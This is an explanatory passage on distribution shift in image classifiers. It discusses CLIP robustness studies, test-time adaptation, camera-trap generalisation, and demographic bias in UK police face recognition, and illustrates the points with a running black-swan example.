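CLIP's gains were larger and more consistent. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP differed from those models in several ways, so they tested five explanations: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions used for classification, and the contrastive loss.

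To isolate the effect of captions, "Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" compared two models trained on the same 463,622 ImageNet images, one with the images' original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags, and the other with ordinary class labels. Relative to its accuracy, the model trained with text was no more robust than the one trained with labels. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

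A second experiment used about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, on which CLIP training does improve robustness. Fang and colleagues trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The result was close to CLIP's:

| Training on the Flickr photographs | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted test sets |
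|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then labels found by matching words | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The tests did not support the other explanations either. Several contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness when used to train models on ImageNet. More than a hundred variations in the captions used for classification changed accuracy greatly, but any gain in effective robustness was the kind that guessing produces. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of a collection lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

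Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training images, and that captions matter mainly because they make it easy to assemble a varied collection. Their experiments support this well for the test sets they used, but partly by ruling out other explanations. They don't identify which images made CLIP robust.

### Removing drawings from the training images

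Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested whether CLIP copes with unfamiliar kinds of images by removing a whole style from the training data. Web collections already contain many sketches and paintings, although earlier researchers often took CLIP's good results on them as a sign that it does. An earlier study had removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still generalised well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that roughly 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images had remained in that collection.

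They started with a version of LAION-400M that has about 200 million images, with near-duplicates removed. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand, then trained classifiers to separate photographs from what they call renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. Strict thresholds excluded the many images that were hard to classify, leaving 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way.

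They then trained CLIP from scratch on different collections of 57 million images each. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

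Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half of what it was with the random sample. The ratio was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs didn't close the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the random sample also contained many of the images that were hard to classify. The second row is better evidence because it differs from the first only in the 13 million replaced images. The replacement raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point.

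The model trained only on photographs still did far better than chance, so it could apply some of what it had learned to drawings. A few renditions may have passed the filter and contributed to this result, since the filter's precision for photographs was 98% on the validation images and 95% on the test images.

Photographs also made the renditions in a mixed collection more useful. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. That is encouraging for rare groups, because it suggests that ten black swans are worth more to a network that has already seen many other birds. (The best mix is unclear. The text of the paper recommends between one and three photographs per rendition, but a figure caption gives the ratio the other way round.)

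Removing every rendition removes a style from all classes at once, so the equivalent in the swan task is removing every dark bird. A web collection without black swans would still have coots and other dark birds, which could help a network recognise a black swan or teach it that dark water birds are not swans. The experiment shows that coverage matters on a very large scale, but predicting accuracy on black swans would require removing only the black swans and retraining CLIP.

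### How often a concept has to appear

Training data may include a concept but have too few examples of it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compared how often 4,029 concepts appear in five training collections with how well models handle them. They tested 10 CLIP models on classification and on matching images with text, and also tested 24 text-to-image models.

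The researchers counted an image only if the concept appeared in its caption and an automatic image tagger also found it in the picture. The concepts included ImageNet's class names, so "black swan" should be among them. The caption search looked for each word of a multi-word name separately, so the caption "a swan on black water" would match "black swan", and only the image tagger could reject the image.

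Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its number of images $n$:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}n$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of images therefore adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. If it adds 10 points, and a collection has 99 white swans for every black one, the expected gap in accuracy is about 20 points. Doubling the collection would add about 3 points for each colour and leave the gap unchanged, at least until accuracy on white swans approached 100%. Closing the gap would require about a hundred times as many black swans.

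The trend doesn't prove that frequency alone determines accuracy. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, and the line describes averages over many concepts, so accuracy on a particular bird could be well above or below it. Udandarao and colleagues ruled out the explanation that common concepts do better only because the training set contains images very similar to the test images. They removed the 50 million most similar images from a collection of 200 million and found the same trend. The trend also held for models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

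"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" reports that most concepts are rare in every web collection it examined, and that largely the same concepts are rare in each, so combining collections may not fill the gaps. The paper also introduces "Let It Wag!", a test collection of rare concepts. Models did much worse on it, including those trained on private data.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that photographs make renditions more useful. This qualifies the account, because the number of images needed then depends on what else is in the collection. The two studies are not fully independent, since Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen co-authored both.

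### Can architecture matter more than data?

In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) argue that a network's design can matter more than the amount of training data. Most current versions of CLIP use transformers, which compare every patch of an image with every other patch. CLIMP instead uses Mamba, which processes patches in sequence, and runs it along four different paths through the image. The researchers suggest that this design makes the network less likely to rely on spurious correlations.

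They trained CLIMP and several transformers on the same 12 million captioned images. The table compares one version of CLIMP with the strongest transformer. The last column gives scores for CLIP models that were trained much more heavily. Huang and colleagues report the scores in the first four rows of that column, and Shabtay and colleagues report the score in the last.

| Test set | Transformer, 12 million pairs | CLIMP, 12 million pairs | CLIP, 400 million pairs or more |
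|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 34.4% | 37.0% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs a standard network misclassified) | 16.3% | 15.6% | 47.9% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 47.8% | 46.6% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.4% | 27.0% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-O | 40.1% | 49.8% | 42.3% |

The claim that design can outweigh data is based on results from ImageNet-O, where CLIMP beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as many captioned images. On the other four test sets, the CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs was 19 to 32 points ahead. The factor of 167 also excludes CLIMP's earlier training. Its image encoder had already been trained on ImageNet, and its text encoder was a pretrained language model.

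CLIMP's lead over the transformer on ImageNetV2 is not evidence of greater robustness. CLIMP also scored higher on ImageNet, with 43.5% against the transformer's 40.7%. A lead of 2.8 points on ImageNet and 2.6 on ImageNetV2 is about what one would expect from a more accurate model with no added effective robustness. The gain of 9.7 points on ImageNet-O is too large to explain this way, so the design may well help on that test.

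There is better evidence that design matters when the data stay the same. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's CLIP transformers with CLIP ResNets of similar size. The transformers' features consistently changed less under nine kinds of image editing, including blur, compression and changes in brightness. But Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes was only weakly related to robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24, so a network that tolerates blur may still fail to recognise a black swan.

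### Recognising the swan and naming its colour

All these tests score only the name of the object. CLIP is also a component of many systems that answer questions about pictures in words, and these can name an object correctly but describe it wrongly. Shown a black swan, such a system might call it a white swan, because swans usually are white. That answer would be correct in the swan task, while "black goose" would be wrong despite giving the right colour.

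A question such as "What is in this picture?" doesn't separate errors about the kind of bird from errors about its colour. A tester can separate them by offering answers that differ in only one property. With CLIP, a choice between "a black swan" and "a black goose" tests whether the model recognises the kind of bird, because the colour is the same in both answers, while a choice between "a black swan" and "a white swan" tests only whether it recognises the colour.

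The tester could also ask a system that gives free-form answers what colour swans are, without showing it a picture, and then ask about photographs of the same swan in white and in black. If the answer is always "white", the system is probably relying on what it learned about swans in general. If it reports the colour correctly but stops calling the bird a swan when it is black, it is failing to recognise the bird. Adding more pictures of black swans might reduce both errors, but a developer who needs only the label "swan" can ignore a wrong colour.

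### Fine-tuning on a narrow set

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, or train it further on photographs from their own task, which can undo some of the benefit of pretraining. Fang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Andreassen and colleagues, who found that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning. The loss depends on the new training images, so standard training doesn't reward the network for keeping abilities that those images don't require.

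However, a model can lose effective robustness and still make fewer errors. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's standard accuracy from 67% to 80% and its shifted accuracy from 61% to 69%. Under the curve assumed in the guessing example, its effective robustness falls from about 7 points to zero, but it is more accurate on both tests.

The risk is greater when the new training set contains a strong spurious correlation. If a developer fine-tunes CLIP on the invented collection of 2,000 birds, the colour rule lowers the training loss as it would for any other network. CLIP's low score on Waterbirds in the comparison by Yang and colleagues came after similar fine-tuning. It shows that pretraining on 400 million web images doesn't protect a model against a shortcut in the final training set. Yang and colleagues didn't report CLIP's score before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much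 it lost.

Further training may also explain a result that Shabtay and colleagues attribute to architecture. They took a transformer whose image encoder had learned from 400 million captioned images and trained it further on their 12 million. It averaged 25.7% on 28 classification tasks, less than both CLIMP and a similar transformer that had started from ImageNet. The researchers see this as evidence that CLIMP's advantage doesn't come from data. But training on the smaller collection may have erased some of what the encoder had learned.

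A safer approach is to leave the pretrained features unchanged and fit only a new last layer on balanced images. This worked well on Waterbirds, even with features learned from ImageNet alone. The swan developer could do the same with CLIP's features, or try zero-shot classification first and keep the ten black swans for testing. Ten images would give only a rough estimate, though. If CLIP got nine right, its true accuracy on black swans could plausibly be anything from about 56% to nearly 100%.

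### Adapting to unlabelled photographs

A developer can also let the model adjust to unlabeled photographs from the new setting while it is in use, a technique called test-time adaptation. Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 such methods for CLIP in June 2026. Some methods change a few of the model's parameters, some store information about earlier photographs, and others only combine predictions for several altered copies of the current photograph.

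A common method of the first kind makes many cropped or otherwise altered copies of a photograph and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. If $\bar p(y)$ is the average probability of label $y$ over these copies, the method adjusts the captions' representation to reduce the entropy

$$H=-\sum_y\bar p(y)\log\bar p(y)$$

Entropy is low when the average prediction strongly favours one label. In the experiments, batches with lower entropy tended to have a higher share of right answers, with a correlation of −0.93.

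Suppose, however, that CLIP assigns average probabilities of 80% to "coot" and 20% to "swan" across the kept copies of a black swan image. The entropy is about 0.50. Raising "coot" to 95% lowers it to about 0.20, whereas shifting probability towards "swan" would at first raise it. The method would therefore make CLIP more confident in the wrong answer. This kind of adaptation can correct an error only if the predictions for the kept copies mostly favour the right label.

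The table shows average accuracy for CLIP without adaptation and for the best method on each type of shift.

| Type of test | Without adaptation | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts (four ImageNet variants) | 57.2% | 63.0% |
| Ten specialised datasets, such as flowers and aircraft | 63.8% | 69.4% |
| Images with noise, blur and similar damage | 25.5% | 35.0% |

A different method was best in each row. The best method for natural shifts also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 66.7% to 70.3%, so the gap between ordinary and shifted images narrowed only from 9.5 to 7.3 points. Even with the best method for damaged images, CLIP's accuracy on them was more than 30 points below its accuracy on clean images.

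Methods that store information from earlier photographs did best on the specialised datasets. They might help at the Australian lake if CLIP recognised most of the black swans, because the correctly labelled birds could serve as examples for the rest. But if CLIP confidently labelled them as coots, a method that stores confident predictions would collect mislabelled examples.

Repeated changes to the model's parameters can also make errors accumulate. When Huang and colleagues let one method keep updating the model without resetting it, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 photographs and eventually to around 3%. Resetting the model after each photograph avoids this, but it also prevents the model from using what it learned from one black swan to classify the next.

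## Failures observed in hospitals, wildlife cameras and face recognition

Outside a benchmark, nobody controls how rare each group is, and the background, camera and subjects often change together, so a failure is easier to measure than to explain. The cases below come from wildlife cameras, hospital records and police searches of face databases. Only the wildlife researchers tested several possible causes separately.

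### The same animals at new locations

A camera trap is a camera fixed in one place that takes pictures when it senses heat or movement. Biologists set up hundreds of them for a single study and would like to label photographs from a few locations and have a network label the rest. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured how well this worked with the networks of the time.

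They used 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on 13,553 images that ten of the cameras had taken on even days. They then tested it on odd-day images from the same ten cameras and on images from nine others. The table shows how often the network named the wrong animal.

| What the network received | Familiar locations | New locations |
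|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, counted as right if any frame of a sequence was right | 5.5% | 12.1% |

The error rate more than doubled in every row, although the animals came from the same region. The two test sets also had a similar mix of species, so Beery and colleagues think the mix probably doesn't explain the gap.

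The scenery around the animal is an obvious possible cause, and cropping the images removes most of it. Cropping reduced errors by more than half at both kinds of location, but the ratio between the two error rates grew slightly, so the scenery can't be the whole explanation. The cropped images still differ in lighting, distance, angle, and whether the camera used infrared or a white flash, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

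Adding more pictures from the same training locations barely improved accuracy at new ones. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. This agrees with the earlier argument that more photographs of white swans won't teach a network about black ones. Using more training locations also made little difference once there were at least two. Beery and colleagues expect the accuracy gap between familiar and new locations to narrow with many more than ten training locations, but they did not test this.

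They also estimate that a classifier needs about 10,000 training images of a species to be as accurate at new locations as it is at familiar ones with 500. That factor of 20 is rough, because the regression lines it comes from fit the data loosely (the average $r^2$ is 0.26).

#### Finding animals before naming them

A second kind of network, a detector, only had to draw a box around each animal, and its performance dropped much less at new locations. On single frames, its score, which combines the share of animals found with the share of correct boxes, fell from about 77% at familiar locations to 71% at new ones. When Beery and colleagues used the most confident frame of each sequence, the detector scored about 85% at both.

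*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposed adapting to a new region by using the same general detector everywhere and training only the species classifier on a smaller set of labelled images from that region. Biologists still have to collect images there, but they need fewer because the detector has already found the animals.

The wildlife-camera data in WILDS, described earlier, test classifiers on new cameras. A new region is harder because it may have species that the training region lacks. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) set competitors the task of classifying animals in a new region, gave them a detector to use, and concluded that the best methods of the time could not handle the task. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a method meant to carry over between regions, using photographs from the African savanna and the American Southwest.

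The African photographs in that evaluation are single-animal crops in which a detector was more than 70% confident, so the test excludes animals that the detector missed. If unusual animals are also harder to detect, the classifier's measured accuracy will be higher than the accuracy of the detector and classifier together.

### Patients in groups that nobody listed

Yang and colleagues used chest X-rays from two hospitals, and a network could do well on the usual measures by learning which hospital an image came from. Someone who knows about the two hospitals can check for this. Checking is harder when the problem involves a group that doctors have not yet recognised as important.

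In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give COVID-19 as an example. The medically relevant groups changed with new variants, vaccination and earlier infections, so a list drawn up early in the pandemic would soon have been out of date. The paper also notes that a model can consistently miss rare subtypes of a disease while scoring well on the disease as a whole.

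Correcting for the known groups doesn't necessarily protect the others. Gourabathina and colleagues study what happens when group DRO omits one group. They prove that any population with at least two groups contains at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either standard training was already optimal for the remaining groups or some group DRO solution does worse than standard training on the omitted group. The theorem doesn't establish how often the second outcome occurs or how large the harm is.

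Their own repair needs no group labels. It starts from a network with standard training and uses labelled cases held back from that training. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the network gave to the true label of case $i$. The case then gets the weight

$$\mu_i=\frac{e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma(1-p_j)}}$$

where a larger $\gamma$ puts more emphasis on cases the network handled badly. The method finds the few directions in the features along which the weighted cases vary most, and learns a correction to the network's output that can use only those directions.

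Two collections of hospital records, GRACE and MIMIC-IV, contain tables of patient data rather than images, and some groups are underrepresented in both. On GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute heart disease, standard training reached 95.1% accuracy on average and 93.3% on the worst group. On intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, it reached 80.0% and 72.1%. The correction raised worst-group accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on GRACE and 6.1 on MIMIC-IV.

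The correction leaves the network's features unchanged, so at least part of the shortfall on MIMIC-IV came from how the network used its features, not from a lack of information about the worst group. Whether underrepresentation caused the rest is unknown, because nobody varied the number of patients in each group. The tests also used stored records, so they don't show how predictions affected patients. Under the same conditions, other repairs made results worse on GRACE, where invariant risk minimization lowered worst-group accuracy to 89.9% and Just Train Twice also did substantially worse than standard training.

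### A police face search

The US standards agency NIST began testing face recognition for differences between demographic groups in 2019, in response to Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades research, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A recent British test is unusually informative because it examined the program that police were using.

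British police use the program to compare a picture of an unknown person with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The program gives each pair of faces a similarity score, rather than choosing from a fixed set of labels like "swan", and returns the database photographs that score highest. Police can set a minimum score, and the program returns no photographs that fall below it.

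The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 test of another company's program. Most of the volunteers were actors and extras, and some were police cadets. The testers searched a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each gender in each of three ethnic groups. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

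With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The groups differ when a threshold is used to separate right matches from wrong ones. The last three columns of the table show how often a search for someone who wasn't in the database returned somebody else.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
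| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Journalists reported that the program produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio is for a threshold of 0.80, and it falls to about 12 at 0.75 and about 5 at 0.70. The figure of 100 is also very uncertain. For white men and women together, the false match rate at 0.80 is 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04%, as one would expect if a single person accounted for all the false matches. However, the gap between white subjects and the other two groups was far too large to be explained by chance.

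#### Was missing training data the cause?

A shortage of Black and Asian faces in the training photographs is a plausible cause of the errors. A network that has seen few people from a group may not learn what distinguishes them, and would then give high similarity scores to pairs of different people. The National Physical Laboratory tested the program but did not examine the photographs its makers had used to train it, so whether this was the cause is an open question.

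This would fit the results for Asian subjects. They had more false matches than white subjects, but the program also found them more reliably, in 97.9% of searches compared with 91.3% at a threshold of 0.90. Their scores seem to be higher for right and wrong matches alike. Black subjects had the most false matches and were also the hardest to find, at 86.9%, so higher scores can't fully explain their results. To settle the matter, someone would have to retrain the program on a different mix of faces and repeat the test.

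The people in the database and the people police search for also affect who gets falsely matched. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of the top false matches were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures, the shares were 9% and 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. The reweighted shares don't measure an innocent person's risk of a false match, which depends on how many people of each group are in the database.

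#### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The police learned of the differences in autumn 2024, over a year before the results were published. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the differences between groups. Forces complained that the program was producing fewer leads, and within weeks the council lowered the threshold again. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14% (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*).

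The 42-point drop is much larger than the laboratory's figures suggest. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only 7 points. Most of the potential matches police lost may have been wrong, or their pictures may have been worse. The test used good photographs with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police often search with images from security cameras and doorbells. A blurred picture may get a low score even against the right person. The documents don't separate right matches from wrong ones, so the 42-point drop is weak evidence of how many useful leads police lost.

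The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the program finds the person in over 99% of searches for someone who is in the database. On the test photographs, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are clear.

#### A new program and more human checks

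The Home Office has also bought a replacement from the company Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its test, the new program has settings with high accuracy and no significant demographic variation. The summary gives no error rates, and "no significant variation" does not rule out differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.85, the old program falsely matched 1.2% of Black women and no white women, and the laboratory considered differences at that level too small to be statistically significant in its test. A difference of that size could still matter over 300,000 searches a year.

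Until the replacement is in general use, police rely on people to catch the errors. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigator is then supposed to look for other evidence. In 2026 the police inspectorate HMICFRS found that investigators did not always look for it before taking action, as reported in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. In a survey of 779 database users, nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

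Essex Police went further and paused its use of a different system, which scans the faces of passers-by for people on a watchlist, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes two tests of Corsight's software. The National Physical Laboratory found that it recognised 89% of people on the watchlist, with no significant differences by gender or ethnicity. In a trial with paid actors, University of Cambridge researchers found that it recognised only 50.7% at the threshold Essex was using. The two tests may have used different versions of the software, so the 38-point gap can't be attributed to street conditions alone, but it is still a good reason to test a system where it will be used.

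A repair can also go wrong by relying on tests of a different program. In its original plan for the threshold, the Essex force cited a value of 0.6 as fair to all groups, but campaigners noticed that the value came from tests of another company's program. Scores from different programs aren't comparable, so a threshold that suits one may be useless for the other.

### What a single case can show

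Beery and colleagues open their paper with three photographs of cows, each shown with its top five labels from a commercial recognition service. The labels for the photograph taken in an Alpine pasture included "mammal". The labels for one of the two beach photographs were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

The beach picture proves that the service can miss a cow, but not how often it does, since the researchers may have looked through many pictures to find a good illustration. It also doesn't show that the beach was the cause. The cow might have been too small in the picture, or "cow" might have been the sixth label, and the other beach picture did get the label "mammal". A fair test would show the same cow at the same size against both a pasture and a beach, and repeat this with many cows, much as Kirichenko and colleagues did with birds on grey backgrounds.

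Wrongful arrests are also hard to attribute to bias in face recognition. A committee of the UK Parliament has written to the government about allegations that police wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after face recognition misidentified them. One such arrest, if confirmed, would show that a false match can get past every human check, but not that the man's ethnicity contributed to the match, because the program also misidentifies white men. HMICFRS looked for evidence and could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

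An absence of known failures is just as hard to interpret. Essex Police reported a single false alert in more than 383,000 attempted matches. This average is reassuring, but without a breakdown by group, it doesn't rule out a much higher rate for a small group. It also doesn't count people on the watchlist whom the system missed.

### Detecting a shift without labels

An operator usually doesn't know the right answers for new photographs, so accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to detect a change from the photographs alone. In experiments with artificial changes to small images, the best approach was to run the existing classifier on old and new images and compare the two sets of outputs with a statistical test.

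For the swan task, let $F_{\text{old}}(z)$ be the share of old photographs to which the classifier gives a swan probability of at most $z$, and $F_{\text{new}}(z)$ the same share for new ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest difference between them:

$$Z=\sup_z\bigl|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\bigr|$$

Suppose the classifier has learned the colour rule and moves to the Australian lake with 500 black swans and 500 coots. Half of the old photographs got a high swan probability and none of the new ones do, so $Z$ is about 0.5. With 50 photographs on each side, a value above about 0.27 is significant at the 5% level, so the operator gets a warning almost at once. But the operator can't tell from the warning whether the classifier is wrong, because a lake with 1,000 coots and no swans would produce the same outputs, all of them correct.

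A small increase in black swans is much harder to detect. If their share of all photographs rises from 0.5% to 2% and that of white swans falls by the same amount, 1.5% of the photographs move from high to low swan probabilities, so $Z$ is about 0.015. With 1,000 photographs in each sample, only differences above about 0.06 are significant. The operator would need roughly 16,000 in each sample to detect a difference of 0.015. If the additional black swans replace coots instead, and the classifier gives both birds the same low swan probability, the outputs don't change, so no number of photographs would trigger a warning.

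Rabanser and colleagues also tried training a second network to tell old photographs from new ones. If it does better than chance on photographs held back from its training, the two sets differ. The operator can then label the photographs that the second network most confidently classifies as new and test the original classifier on them. This takes little effort and helps show whether the shift is reducing the classifier's accuracy. The second network can also detect differences that do not show up in the original classifier's outputs.

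This test can also miss rare birds. Suppose the old collection has no black swans, the new one has 2%, and nothing else has changed. Even a perfect second network could recognise only those 2% as new and would have to guess about the rest, so its accuracy would be 51%. With 1,000 held-back photographs, chance alone typically shifts the accuracy by about 1.6 points, more than the one-point gain over guessing. Rabanser and colleagues stress that their tests compare whole collections and can't decide whether a single image is unusual, which the rejection methods described earlier are designed to do.

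An operator can improve the odds of finding these errors by testing each location separately. If all the black swans live on one lake, they may appear in half of its photographs even though they appear in only 2% of the total. Separate tests won't help if the swans are spread thinly over a hundred lakes, and the operator will probably first learn of the errors when a birdwatcher reports them.
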